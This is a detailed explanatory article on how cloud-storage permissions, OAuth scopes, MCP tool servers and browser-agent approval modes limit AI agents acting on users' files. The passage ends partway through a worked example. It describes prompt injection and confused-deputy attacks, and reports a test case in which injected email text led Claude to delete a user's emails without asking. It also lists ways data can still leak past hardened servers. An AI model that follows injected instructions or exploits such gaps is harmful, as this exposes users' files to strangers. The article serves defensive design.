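# Permission design for AI agents acting on users' files, cloud storage and shared links

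## How file sharing works and what changes when an agent does it

Permission design for AI agents determines which actions an agent may take on a person's files without asking, which it may take only after asking, and which it may not take at all. An agent here is a language-model system that acts through tools or a browser. Agents now search, edit, copy and move documents in cloud storage services such as Google Drive and Microsoft's SharePoint, and some can also change who else may open a document. They generally do this with the rights of the person they work for.

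The access rules in these services predate agents. Their designers had in mind people who press a Share button and ordinary programs that do what their code specifies. An agent has a person's access rights, but how it uses them depends partly on whatever text it has just read, and the rules don't account for that.

### Permission entries

Google Drive keeps an access list for every file. Each permission entry in the list names who has access and in what role. Google's *REST Resource*, the reference page for programmers who work with these entries, gives four possible values for the `type` field: `user`, `group`, `domain` (everyone with an account at an organisation's web domain) and `anyone`. A user or group entry needs an email address, and a domain entry needs the domain's name. An `anyone` entry needs neither. It creates a public link, which lets anyone who has it open the file without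 signing in.

The `role` field sets what the named party may do. In Google's *Roles and permissions*, a reader can view the file, a commenter can also add comments, a writer can also edit, and an owner has full control. Drive's interface labels the reader "Viewer" and the writer "Editor". Shared drives, which belong to a team rather than one person, add two managerial roles.

The `allowFileDiscovery` field determines whether people can find the file by searching, and it applies only to `domain` and `anyone` entries. The `expirationTime` field sets when access ends, up to a year ahead. Drive accepts it only on `user` and `group` entries, so it cannot be used to make a public link expire.

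Suppose that Maria works at a firm whose addresses end in example.com, and that she owns a budget spreadsheet with three entries:

| Who | Role | Can search find the file? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria (`user`) | owner | field does not apply | none |
| finance@example.com (`group`) | commenter | field does not apply | 31 December 2026 |
| `anyone` | reader | no | Drive accepts none |

The third line lets anyone with the link open this spreadsheet. The finance staff can also comment on it until the end of the year. After that they can only read it, and only if they still have the link, so Maria could not keep them out by deleting their line early. The broadest entry determines who can open the file, which is easy to miss in a list of names.

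Outside recipients, meaning people, groups or addresses that do not belong to the file owner's organisation, are harder to spot. If Maria adds an auditor at another company, the new line has the type `user`, just as it would for a colleague, and only the address shows that the auditor is outside the organisation. Even the address may be misleading for a group, because a group at example.com can have members from elsewhere.

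In Google Drive, a folder passes its access entries down to everything inside it, and a file moved into another folder takes on that folder's entries, according to *共用檔案、資料夾和雲端硬碟*, the Chinese edition of Google's guide to sharing files, folders and drives. An agent that only tidies files can therefore make one public by moving it into a public folder, without taking any action labeled as sharing.

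According to the guide, the owner of a file in a personal Drive can add entries, and so can any writer, unless the owner has switched this off for writers or the writer's own access has an end date. In a shared drive, writers can always share files, but only a manager can share a folder. Most people who can edit a file can therefore also share it. When they share it with a user or group, Drive sends the recipient an email by default, and the request can include a personal message, according to Debian's *drive_v3.permissions.html*, a packaged copy of Google's documentation for Python programmers. Drive sends no such email for a public link, so a link that an agent creates by mistake may go unnoticed for some time.

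### Scopes limit the application

A permission entry limits what a person can do. When a program acts for that person, an OAuth scope also limits what the program can do. OAuth is a standard that lets a program use a person's account without their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems before OAuth: programs stored passwords and gained far more access than they needed, and people could revoke a program's access only by changing their password, which cut off every other program too.

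OAuth lets a program use an access token instead of a person's password. When the program requests access, the person signs in at an authorization server and consents. The server then issues the program a token with a particular scope and lifetime, which the storage service checks on each request. Hardt's example is a printing service that fetches a customer's stored photos without receiving her password.

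A scope is the named set of operations that the user's consent allows an application to perform. Google writes each scope as a short string that identifies the service, the kind of data and the level of access. Google's *DriveScopes* lists ten scopes for Drive. The broadest, `drive`, lets an application see, edit, create and delete all of a person's files. `drive.readonly` lets it see and download all of them but not change anything. `drive.file` lets it see, download, edit and delete only the files that the person uses with that application.

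An assistant can act on a file only if both the user's role on that file and the scope granted to the assistant allow the action. Maria owns the budget, so she can share it. If she has granted her assistant only `drive.readonly`, the assistant cannot share it for her, because Google requires `drive` or `drive.file` for any request that creates a permission entry. If the assistant has the full `drive` scope but tries to share a file on which Maria is only a reader, the request fails because her role doesn't allow sharing.

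The two scopes that let an application edit ordinary files are the same two that let it create permission entries. No scope on the list allows an application to edit documents but not share them, or to share them with colleagues but not with strangers. A designer who wants either restriction has to build it outside the scopes.

### Tool calls and browser clicks

Many agents reach a storage service through an MCP server, a service that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments that the tool accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays out the exchange. The agent application asks the server for its list of tools and passes the list to the language model. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The application sends this call to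 the server, the server carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which reads it before choosing the next step. The core of a call to an imaginary sharing tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "share_file",
  "arguments": {
    "file": "budget-2027",
    "type": "user",
    "email": "auditor@example.org",
    "role": "reader"
  }
}
```

A sensible rule would depend on the tool call's arguments. Changing `user` to `anyone` and removing the address makes `share_file` create a public link instead of sharing the file with a specific person. A rule that allows or blocks `share_file` by name alone treats both calls the same.

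A browser agent instead reads the web page, as text or as a screenshot, and clicks and types as the user would. It needs no MCP server and usually no OAuth scope for the storage service, because Maria has already signed in and the service treats every click as hers. When the agent shares a file, there is no `share_file` call to intercept, only a click at the spot on the page where the "Share" button is. The service generally lets the agent do anything Maria can do.

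### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The model receives the user's request and the results of tool calls as text in one stream. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Google's documentation for its Drive server for agents warns that files from unverified sources may contain hidden instructions that hijack the session and let an attacker modify, steal or delete the user's data.

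The attacker only has to put text in front of Maria's agent, by sharing a document or sending an email, and doesn't need access to her account. Google advises screening the model's inputs and outputs, keeping the agent away from unverified documents, and reviewing everything it does. Avoiding unverified documents is hard for anyone whose job is reading what other people send.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a "confused deputy". Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the case of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had the right to write to a protected directory, where the operators also kept their billing records. A user without that right named the billing file as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The system had checked that the compiler was allowed to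 write there, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

An agent under injected instructions is a deputy of this kind, because it has wide rights and uses them as someone else wishes. The access list permits the action because Maria could have shared the file herself, and the scope permits it because she consented to the scope. Both checks work as designed. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance, servers should treat an identifier that they hand out and later calls pass back as a name, not as proof of a right, and should check the caller's authorization on every call. This rule is sound and stops a stranger who has guessed an identifier, but it does not help when the caller is Maria's own agent with a valid token.

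### Three treatments of an action

Access rights alone can't determine which actions an agent should take, so designers also sort the actions into three groups. The agent may not take a barred action, even if the user approves it. It may take an approval-only action only after the user confirms that particular action. It may take any other action without asking. Calls to the same tool can fall into all three groups, depending on their arguments. For example, a designer might allow sharing with a colleague, require approval for sharing with an outside recipient, and bar public links.

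If the software blocks an agent from creating public links, neither injected instructions nor a user who clicks without looking can override the block. However, a user who does want a public link has to make it by hand. Requiring approval instead keeps the agent more useful, but it protects users only as far as they read the prompts carefully, and that depends a good deal on what the prompts show. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, applications should show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent data leaks. If a prompt asking whether to share a file doesn't name the recipient, the user can't judge whether to approve it. A user who has approved thirty harmless actions in a morning also probably won't read the next prompt very closely.

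The same specification states that a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation rather than a requirement. Model Context Protocol (2025), the previous version, states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. Developers therefore have to build the safeguard into a particular piece of software, and which software they choose determines what information the safeguard can use.

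### Four places for a guard

The easiest place to put a rule is in the model's instructions, the text that a developer gives the model before the user's request arrives. For example, the instructions might forbid creating public links. Such a rule can depend on anything in the model's context, including the user's words and the content of the documents, so it can cover distinctions that an access list can't express, such as whether the user actually asked for the auditor to have the file. However, the model lacks information about group membership and the file's existing access entries unless the agent looks them up. A more serious problem is that the model that has to follow the rule also reads the injected text. The instruction may make a bad action less likely, but it can't block the action if the model attempts it.

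Ordinary code in the agent application can stop a sharing call. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls this application the host. One host runs several clients, each connected to a single server, so it has access to the conversation, every call and its arguments before the call is sent, and the traffic with all the servers. It can detect that the agent has just opened an email from a stranger through one server and is now trying to share a file through another. The host is also the natural place for a confirmation prompt.

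The application doesn't have the storage service's own information, such as who belongs to a group or which permissions a folder will pass down. Servers may attach notes describing how their tools behave, but an application must treat those notes as untrusted unless it trusts the server. With a browser agent, the application has even less information, because it has to work out from the page what a click will do. The application's rules also apply only to itself, so if Maria connects a second assistant to the same account, that assistant will have its own rules or none.

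A guard in the tool server covers every application that connects to that server. The server receives the tool's name, the arguments and the user's authorization, but ordinarily not the conversation, because the protocol deliberately limits how much of the prompts servers can see. The protocol also no longer links requests through a session, according to the announcement of its July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). So when a server receives a request to share the budget with an outside address, it has no direct way to determine whether the request came from Maria or from text in a document.

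The tool server can still limit an agent in two ways. It can leave a tool off its list, which is about the firmest block possible for an agent that goes through the server. It can also hold a call and reply that it needs further input. The application then asks the user and sends the call again with the answer. Google uses this second mechanism in its Workspace servers for actions such as sharing or trashing files. Its weakness is that the server relies on the application to show the question to a person and return that person's answer. A browser agent bypasses the tool server altogether.

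Every request, including one made through a browser, goes to the storage service. The service holds the full access list, the group memberships and the organisation's own domains, so it can determine whether a recipient is an outsider far more reliably than a model can by guessing from an address. It has no record of why a request was made. A token identifies the application that sent the request, but when an agent clicks in a browser, the service may be unable to detect that an agent was involved. Rules set in the storage service therefore tend to apply to both people and agents, and an administrator who forbids public links to stop an agent also forbids them for staff.

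Google's *Restrict the access users can give to files* describes one such rule. Drive prompts people to widen access when, for example, they email a link to somebody who cannot open the file. An administrator can limit the choices in that prompt to the named recipients, or to those recipients and the organisation, or can keep the public option if the organisation permits sharing outside it. If the file belongs to somebody else, the choices follow the settings of the owner's unit, so a member of a department with looser settings cannot apply them to a stricter department's file. The rule covers only these prompts, which an agent bypasses when it sends Drive a direct request to create a permission entry. The setting also does not remove access that people already have.

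## Which actions Claude in Chrome bars and which it must ask about

When an agent works through a browser, the storage service treats its clicks as the user's and no tool server sits in between, so most of the protection has to come from the agent's own application. Claude in Chrome, a well-documented example, is an extension for Google's Chrome browser made by the AI company Anthropic. It lets Anthropic's Claude models read pages, click buttons and fill in forms on websites where the user has already signed in. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood on 12 November 2026, Claude is barred from some actions and needs the user's approval for others. For everything else, the user picks a mode that sets how often Claude stops to ask.

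### Manual, Auto and Skip

In Manual mode, Claude asks before it acts, but how much one approval covers depends on which side panel the user has. In the older panel, Claude writes a plan that names the websites it will use and the approach it will take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works through it alone, but stops to ask before sensitive steps, such as downloading a file, and before departing from the plan. The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, and has no plan. Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action once, allow everything on the website, or refuse.

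In Auto mode, Claude keeps working while an automatic check reviews each action for signs of prompt injection or private data leaving the account. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking at every step. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes two classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into safe and suspect. One scans what Claude reads, and the other checks what Claude is about to do.

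In Skip mode, Claude acts without asking, and nothing checks its actions automatically. Anthropic recommends it only to users who completely trust every file, app and action involved in the task. Few people whose Drive contains documents from outside their organisation could meet that condition.

The 2 August 2026 version of the guide listed no default mode. By 30 August, Anthropic had added the Cowork panel to the guide, with Auto as the panel's default mode. Panel users who keep that default therefore rely on an automatic check for most decisions.

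Users can also set a website to "Always allow", but Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting authorizations. Administrators of company plans can limit Claude to an allowlist of websites or block particular ones. These controls are coarse for cloud storage, because Maria's private budget, a stranger's document and the Share button are all on the same website.

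### What the lists contain

| Treatment | Actions in the guide, 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approval-only in every mode | Modifying permissions settings; granting authorizations; entering potentially sensitive information into websites; permanent deletion, including emptying the trash and deleting emails, files or messages |
| Barred | Purchases, trades and other financial transactions; investment or financial advice; creating accounts; handling sensitive card or ID data; changes to system files; downloads from untrusted sources; carrying out instructions found in emails or web content |

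Permanent deletion is a recent addition to the first row. Anthropic listed it as barred on both 2 and 30 August 2026. By November Anthropic had moved it to the approval-only list and removed "permanently deleting files" from examples elsewhere in the guide of what Claude cannot do. Since both passages changed, the move looks deliberate, but the guide gives no reason for it.

Both treatments are defensible. If Claude is barred from emptying the trash, Maria has to do it herself, which takes only a few seconds. Asking for her approval instead lets Claude finish the clean-up she requested, but one careless click can then destroy files for good.

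The rule on purchases, by contrast, has become stricter. When Anthropic announced the extension's pilot in August 2025, Claude asked users before making purchases, but a year later the guide barred purchases altogether. An organisation that bases its own policy on these lists should record the date of the version it used and recheck the page periodically.

Anthropic's two help pages also disagree about sensitive data. The permissions guide requires approval for entering potentially sensitive information, while the safety guide, as it stood on 21 November, lists "inputting sensitive data" among the prohibited actions. A user could fairly conclude from the first page that Claude will type a client's home address into a form if she agrees, and from the second that it will refuse.

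### Whether "permissions settings" covers sharing

The guide has no entry for sharing a document. The nearest is "modifying permissions settings", which Anthropic does not define. Sharing a file in Google Drive means adding a permission entry, so if the phrase covers any change to permissions, Claude must ask Maria before it adds the auditor or creates a public link. If the phrase covers only the settings pages of a browser, an account or a device, sharing a spreadsheet is an ordinary click, and in Auto mode the automatic check would decide whether it goes ahead.

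"Granting authorizations" is no clearer. It most naturally means giving an application an OAuth scope on a consent screen, but it could also mean giving a person access to a file.

The difference matters if Maria has set Drive to "Always allow". The list of actions that still need approval on such a website includes granting authorizations but not modifying permissions settings, while the list that applies in every mode includes both. It's unclear from the guide which list takes priority. If the second does, Claude still has to ask before changing a permission on an always-allowed website.

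Even the broad reading leaves a gap, because Claude can expose the budget by moving it into a public folder, without opening anything that looks like a permissions setting. A rule based on an action's result would cover this case. It could require approval for any action that lets a new person, group or domain open a file, or that gives someone a higher role. This rule would be harder to build into a browser agent, because the agent would have to check a folder's access list before moving a file into it.

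### Other conflicts in the wording

Anthropic writes that Claude needs explicit permission for the approval-only actions "regardless of your permission mode", but the guide describes Skip as a permission mode in which Claude doesn't pause to ask. These two statements can't both be literally true.

They would be consistent if Skip removed only the routine prompts and kept the few for sensitive actions. Anthropic's August 2025 announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, gives this reading some support, because the "autonomous mode" of that time kept certain safeguards for highly sensitive actions. They would also be consistent if the user's original request counted as explicit permission, so that Claude would not need to ask again if Maria had told it to share the budget with the auditor. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is safer to assume that Claude might not ask when Skip is on.

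If nothing checks actions automatically in Skip mode, the bar on modifying system files, for example, may depend only on the model's training and instructions. The guide doesn't identify which software enforces each entry on the barred list, so readers can't tell whether a bar is built into ordinary code or only written in the model's instructions, which is much weaker.

Claude must ask before downloading a file, and it may not download files from untrusted sources. Anthropic doesn't explain what makes a source trusted, which is ambiguous in cloud storage. If a stranger shares a spreadsheet with Maria through Drive, she trusts the website but has no reason to trust the stranger. The guide also doesn't list any file types that Claude should refuse.

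The last barred entry, completing instructions from emails or web content, differs in kind from the others because it depends on why Claude is clicking. Software can recognise account creation, for example, from the page itself. Suppose the auditor emails to ask for the budget, and Maria tells Claude to deal with her inbox. Sharing the file completes an instruction from an email, but it may also be exactly what she wants. A strict reading of the rule forbids a good deal of ordinary office work, while a looser one requires Claude to judge which instructions have the user's backing, and prompt injection is an attack on that judgement.

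### What OpenAI and Google confirm

OpenAI takes a different approach with ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and keeps its own sign-ins. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as it stood on 28 November 2026, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website, unless the user has chosen a looser setting. It is also designed to ask before any action that could be hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment, even on a website the user has already allowed.

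OpenAI gives bookings and payments as examples of actions that are hard to reverse, but does not mention sharing files. Sharing ought to count too, because Maria can delete the auditor's permission entry in seconds but can't take back a copy the auditor has already downloaded. ChatGPT has to infer that on its own.

The gap mattered less in July 2026, when OpenAI limited the cloud browser to public pages and it could not sign in, make payments or open Maria's private files. By November, users could sign in through a secure form, and the session carried over to later tasks until it expired. OpenAI had given the agent access to private accounts without adding a specific rule about who else may see their contents.

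OpenAI has also loosened its treatment of downloads. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the agent could not download files, run code in the browser or reach the computer's file system, according to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. The company then scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent features into ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, as it announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The browser in the new desktop app can start downloads and "may ask before saving a file", according to *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, so users can't rely on being asked.

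One OpenAI help page, *ChatGPT agent*, gives sharing files as an example of what the agent could do on a signed-in website. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product. The page says the agent would ask for confirmation of "high-impact actions" but doesn't state whether sharing is one of them.

Google's browser agent is a feature of Gemini in Chrome called auto browse. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, as it stood on 26 August 2026, Gemini may hand some steps back for the user to complete, an option that Anthropic's lists don't include. Google's examples are completing a payment, accepting terms of service and creating an account. For other actions, including sending communications, submitting web forms and modifying the user's data, Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation. Users also review a plan before the task starts. Google had not yet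 described this review in April.

Google doesn't mention file sharing either. Adding the auditor by email address might count as sending a communication, because Drive emails the new recipient by default. Creating a public link shares the file more broadly but sends nothing to anyone, so it would require a prompt only if "modifying your data" includes changing a file's access list.

| Action | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT cloud browser | Gemini auto browse |
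|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a file | Not named; approval if it counts as "modifying permissions settings" | Not named; approval if it counts as hard to reverse | Not named; approval if it counts as "modifying your data" |
| Permanent deletion | Approval-only | Not named; approval if it counts as hard to reverse | Not named; approval if it counts as "modifying your data" |
| Downloading a file | Approval; barred if the source is untrusted | Not named | Not named |
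| Payment | Barred | Approval | User may have to take over |
| Creating an account | Barred | Approval if it counts as an account commitment | User may have to take over |

All three companies have thought most about money and accounts. Anthropic's lists are the most specific about files, which makes them easier to test and their omissions easier to find. A general standard such as "hard to reverse" can cover actions nobody thought to list, but a model has to apply it correctly each time.

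### How often injected instructions succeed

Anthropic published test results with the August 2025 pilot, which it limited to 1,000 subscribers. Its testers wrote 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios and measured how often hidden instructions got Claude to do what the attacker wanted. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

In one successful attack, an attacker posing as the user's employer sent an email asking for emails to be deleted as "mailbox hygiene" and claiming that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the new safeguards, it identified the message as suspicious and left the emails alone.

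Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions placed in invisible form fields or in a tab's title. The safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had aimed its defences at these four types, so the result is little evidence of how well they work against others.

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without fully reliable protection was a good idea. For example, an attacker can send a user as many emails as he likes, so a defence that fails once in nine attempts will fail soon.

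Anthropic's safety guide reports a much lower current attack success rate, below 0.08%, for Claude Opus 4.8 with the extension's present safeguards. The figure comes from an internal test that used a combination of attack techniques already known to work. It isn't directly comparable with the 2025 results because the attacks were different, and Anthropic warns that new attacks may fall outside its evaluations. At a rate just under 0.08%, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts could still expect up to eight successes.

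Anthropic called permissions the first line of defence, but it ran all of the 2025 tests in autonomous mode, where Claude acts mostly without asking. The tests therefore measure how well the model and its classifiers resist an attack, but not how many of the remaining attacks a user would have stopped at a permission prompt.

### Approval fatigue

A permission prompt helps only if the user refuses the wrong action. If an injected instruction reaches a prompt with probability *p* and the user approves it with probability *q*, the attack succeeds with probability *p* × *q*. For example, if *p* is 11.2%, a user who approves 95% of bad requests lowers the attack's success rate only to 10.6%, while a user who approves 20% of them lowers it to 2.2%.

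Approval fatigue is the tendency of *q* to rise as the number of prompts increases. The three companies' guides contain no figures on how often users approve or refuse, so *q* can't be estimated from them. However, *q* could rise a lot in the Cowork panel's manual mode, because tidying a folder with forty clicks can produce forty prompts.

Anthropic presents Auto mode partly as a way to avoid these interruptions. It replaces many prompts about harmless actions with a few about actions that the automatic check flags, and a user who sees two prompts in a morning may read them. But when the check misses a bad action, the user never sees it. The company reports that outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past the check before release, but the permissions guide gives no failure rate. For work with real consequences, including work on important files, Anthropic suggests watching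 the task closely or switching back to Manual.

The best argument for asking is that some facts are available only to the user. No classifier can determine from the page whether Maria promised the budget to the auditor last week. Asking too little can also annoy people. Futurism quoted a user of Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, who complained that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to. One complaint is thin evidence, but it suggests that users don't simply want fewer questions.

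Anthropic holds users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, and Google holds users responsible for Gemini's mistakes during a task. This is another reason to design the permission prompts well, because holding users responsible is hard to defend if the prompts come too often for anyone to read them all carefully.

For files, this suggests that prompts should be rare and specific. An agent can read and summarise documents without asking. It should ask each time before sharing with an outside recipient, because such sharing is uncommon and only the user knows whether she intended it. Barring the agent from creating public links is a minor inconvenience, since a person can create one by hand in a few seconds.

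### Tying an approval to one action

A specific prompt is of little use if the approval covers more than the prompt described, as it does with "Allow all for this website" in Claude's Cowork panel. If Maria clicks it so that Claude can open a folder, she also approves much of what Claude does on that website afterwards, apart from the actions that Anthropic protects separately.

OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a similar arrangement for an extension that works in the user's signed-in Chrome. As of 22 June 2026, Codex asked about each new website by its host name, and the user could allow the website for the current chat or permanently. Approval by host name doesn't distinguish reading a document from sharing it. The rule for browser history was stricter, because Codex had to ask each time it used the history and the user couldn't allow this permanently. OpenAI could have applied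 the same rule to changes in file access.

OpenAI's sample code for developers includes an example of narrower approval, in which a model has to create a visitor badge for someone called Mira. The confirmation function receives each proposed action with its arguments and approves only typing exactly "Mira" into the name field and clicking the button that creates the badge. Afterwards, the program reads the page to verify that the right badge exists, so it doesn't depend on the model's report of success.

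In another example, the program guards against the page changing between approval and action. The model may click only on a control that reveals a parcel's details. The program checks that the proposed click falls inside that control, then checks again immediately before clicking. If the control has moved, the program stops with an error.

The same method would work for Maria's budget. Her approval would record the file, the auditor's address, the reader role and that she had agreed to one use. Just before clicking "Send", the application would read the sharing window again and check each item against her approval. If the window showed a second recipient, or an editor role where she had approved a reader, the approval would lapse and Claude would have to ask again. After the file was shared, the application would read the access list to check that it had gained the new entry and no others.

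In a browser, the application has to extract these details from a page that another company can redesign at any time. If it can't read the recipient or the role with confidence, it can't attach the approval to them, and the sensible fallback is to let the user press the button herself, as Google may already ask users to do for payments.

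## How Google Drive's server for agents limits sharing

A tool server avoids the problem of reading a web page because it receives the file and the action as named arguments. Its developer also decides which actions it offers. Google opened such a server for Drive as a public preview on 1 May 2026 and made it generally available in late November, alongside servers for Gmail, Docs, Sheets and other parts of its Workspace office suite.

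Until then, most agents had used Drive's REST interface, which ordinary programs use to send Drive requests. Google built that interface "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent", according to its announcement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*. But an agent's token is valid whether Maria or a stranger's document prompted the request, which is the confused deputy problem again.

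### The agent's client and its scopes

Before an application can ask Maria for access, its developer registers an OAuth client, which identifies the application to Google. For the Drive server, the developer has to select "Use this client for an AI-powered agent", and Google rejects requests from clients without that setting. An application that also has features unrelated to agents needs a second client for them. The setting lets an administrator tell agents from other programs and block either group separately, but it doesn't limit what an agent may do.

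Service accounts, which belong to programs, are exempt from the agent setting because they can't carry it. An administrator can authorise one to act as any user in the organisation, and the server relies on the limits the administrator has set. The server still requests approval for sensitive actions, but there may be nobody to answer when a program runs overnight.

Google tells developers to request two scopes, `drive.readonly` and `drive.file`. With both, Maria's assistant can read every file she can open but can change only the files she uses with the assistant's application. If she hasn't used her budget with it, the assistant can read the budget but not edit it.

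An application with the narrower scope, `drive.file`, can still share any file it made itself, because Drive accepts that scope for creating permission entries. Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents, appears to depend on this. Arcade says its default connection to Google doesn't support the broader scopes, but its *Google Drive* lists sharing files with other users among the functions of Arcade's server.

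An assistant with both scopes therefore can't share Maria's old files, but it can read them, copy their contents into a new file and share that file. Google has to rely on the server's tools to prevent this.

### A tool list without sharing

In November 2026 the Drive server had fifteen tools. Nine could only read, for example by searching for files, fetching their content or looking up their permission entries. Five could make changes: `create_file`, `copy_file`, `update_file`, `upload_file_revision` and `trash_file`. The last, `request_access`, was for requesting access to a file that Maria couldn't open.

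None of the server's fifteen tools grants access to anyone else. The assistant can tell Maria who may open the budget, but it can't add the auditor, even with her approval. Sharing is therefore barred for any agent that uses the server, whereas Microsoft gives agents a sharing tool in SharePoint. Maria has to add the auditor herself, which is little work if she shares a few files a week but more if she manages a project with forty outside contractors.

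The `create_file` tool has no argument for sharing either. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, it accepts a title, content and a parent folder, but no recipient. Its only argument about access, `inheritedPermissionsDisabled`, works only on folders and can only reduce access, by excluding people who would otherwise inherit it from the parent folder.

Google's descriptions of the server don't quite match this list. In May, Google's *New: Agent tools and security updates for Google Workspace developers* (2026) included "permissions management" among the Drive server's functions. The current setup guide gives file sharing as an example of an action that needs approval, and Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that users must confirm changes to Drive's sharing permissions.

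The most likely explanation is that the later descriptions cover several products at once. Help Net Security attributes the confirmations to Google's command-line interface as well as its servers. That interface lets an agent on the user's own computer send typed commands to Workspace, and it may well include sharing. Google may also be planning a sharing tool for the server. An organisation that relies on the server having no such tool should check the server's list of tools regularly, because `drive.file` already permits sharing and a new tool might work without asking users for consent again.

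The list also limits only agents that use the server. An application can send the same token directly to the REST interface, which supports creating permission entries. New terms require agents to connect through Google's MCP servers or the command-line interface. Help Net Security reports that technical enforcement will start on 1 February 2027.

It's unclear how strict the enforcement will be. Gerke, in *Google zieht die Zügel an*, reports that agents that keep calling the REST interface will be limited to the free tier's quotas, whatever plan their developers pay for. If that is the only penalty, it will slow an agent that copies thousands of documents but won't stop one that makes a file public, which takes a single request. Conventional applications may still use REST, so Google also depends on developers to declare their agents honestly.

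### Files the server hides

A call to one of the fifteen tools also has to concern an eligible file. According to Google's *Drive MCP file eligibility*, the user needs at least the reader role, and the server refuses:

- files whose settings prevent downloading, copying or printing
- files with client-side encryption, which scrambles the content before it reaches Google
- files that Drive has marked as spam or malware
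- files in the trash
- files that an organisation's context rules put out of reach, for example because of the device in use

The server applies the context rules strictly. If an agent runs in the background and Google lacks the information to evaluate a rule, the file is ineligible.

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which check a file's content or label, hide a file from agents only if they restrict downloading, copying or printing. Suppose Maria's firm labels its salary spreadsheet Confidential and has a rule that warns people before they share such files outside the firm. The assistant can still read the spreadsheet unless an administrator attaches a download restriction to the label.

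The assistant receives an error if it requests an ineligible file directly, but when it searches, the server leaves such files out of the results without notifying the assistant or the user. Maria might therefore ask for a summary of all her supplier contracts and get one that omits the encrypted ones. Google acknowledges that users may see files in Drive that their agents can't find.

Hiding files is a strong protection, because an agent can't leak text it never received. But at present, a download restriction meant to hide a file from the assistant can also hinder Maria's colleagues. Help Net Security reports that Google plans to let administrators and users block outside companies' agents from accessing particular emails, files and folders, which would remove most of this problem.

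An eligible file can still contain injected instructions, so Google requires developers to screen prompts and responses for them. Developers can use Google's screening service, Model Armor, or another method, which they must document so that users can accept the risk. The sample command in Google's instructions turns on filters for malicious web addresses and dangerous content but doesn't specify one for prompt injection, so a developer who copies it should check that such a filter is active.

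### Approval through a form

For sensitive actions, the server pauses the call and requests the user's approval through form elicitation, one of two modes described in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025). In form mode, a server requests structured information from the user, such as a yes or no, and can specify which answers are valid. In URL mode, it directs the user to a web address for exchanges too sensitive for the application to handle.

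Google's examples of sensitive actions include trashing files, sharing files, sending emails, changing shared calendar events and "accessing shared data". The last could mean anything from opening a colleague's document to writing in a folder that outsiders can read.

The server asks users to confirm actions under policies that their IT administrators set, according to Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026), a Japanese account of the launch. An agent can do routine work such as drafting an email without approval, but it needs the user's approval to email outsiders, change sharing permissions or make bulk edits. Google records both the agent's actions and the user's approvals in an audit log.

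Some applications can't display these forms. For them, Google gives the Drive server and most of its other Workspace servers a second address ending in `/mcp/v1self`. This address offers only the tools and results that need no form under the default policy. This is a sensible way to handle older software, which loses functions instead of skipping the approvals. A stricter policy can still require approval for a particular call on this address.

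Applications that do support forms use the address ending in `/mcp/v1`. If such an application has its own confirmation prompts, Google recommends setting them to "Always allow" for the Workspace servers, so that users don't have to approve everything twice. That should reduce approval fatigue, but it means that only Google's list of sensitive actions determines when users are asked to confirm. With its own prompts off, the application can't ask Maria to confirm an action based on something in the conversation, which the server can't access.

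Google labels the `create_file` tool "open world", meaning that it can affect people or systems outside the user's environment. An application could use this label to decide when to prompt the user, but under the recommended setting, the label triggers no prompt.

### Access that a new file inherits

A programmer who publishes on GitHub as c0webster has also removed sharing from a server for agents, a modified version of an existing Google Workspace server intended for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. According to its README, reproduced in Glama's server directory as *Hardened Google Workspace MCP*, the agent can draft emails but not send them, and can create files but not share them. It also can't set up automatic email forwarding or add guests to calendar events, since invitations can carry data too.

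The author warns that data can still leak in three ways. The agent can create a document in a folder that outsiders can already access, write in a document that an attacker has shared with the user, or write code that calls Google's interfaces directly. Google's server also has the first two gaps, and it has the third wherever the agent can run code and obtain the token.

The first gap can arise without an attacker. Suppose the assistant created a folder called Audit 2026 for Maria, who then manually shared it with auditor@example.org as a reader. The assistant also drafted a questionnaire in the folder. Maria now asks the assistant for a second version that includes the finance team's private comments on each answer.

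1. The assistant calls `copy_file` with the questionnaire's ID and a new title, but doesn't specify a folder.
2. The server puts the copy in the same folder as the original, which is the default in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* if the user can write there.
3. Drive passes the folder's permission entries down to the copy, including the auditor's.
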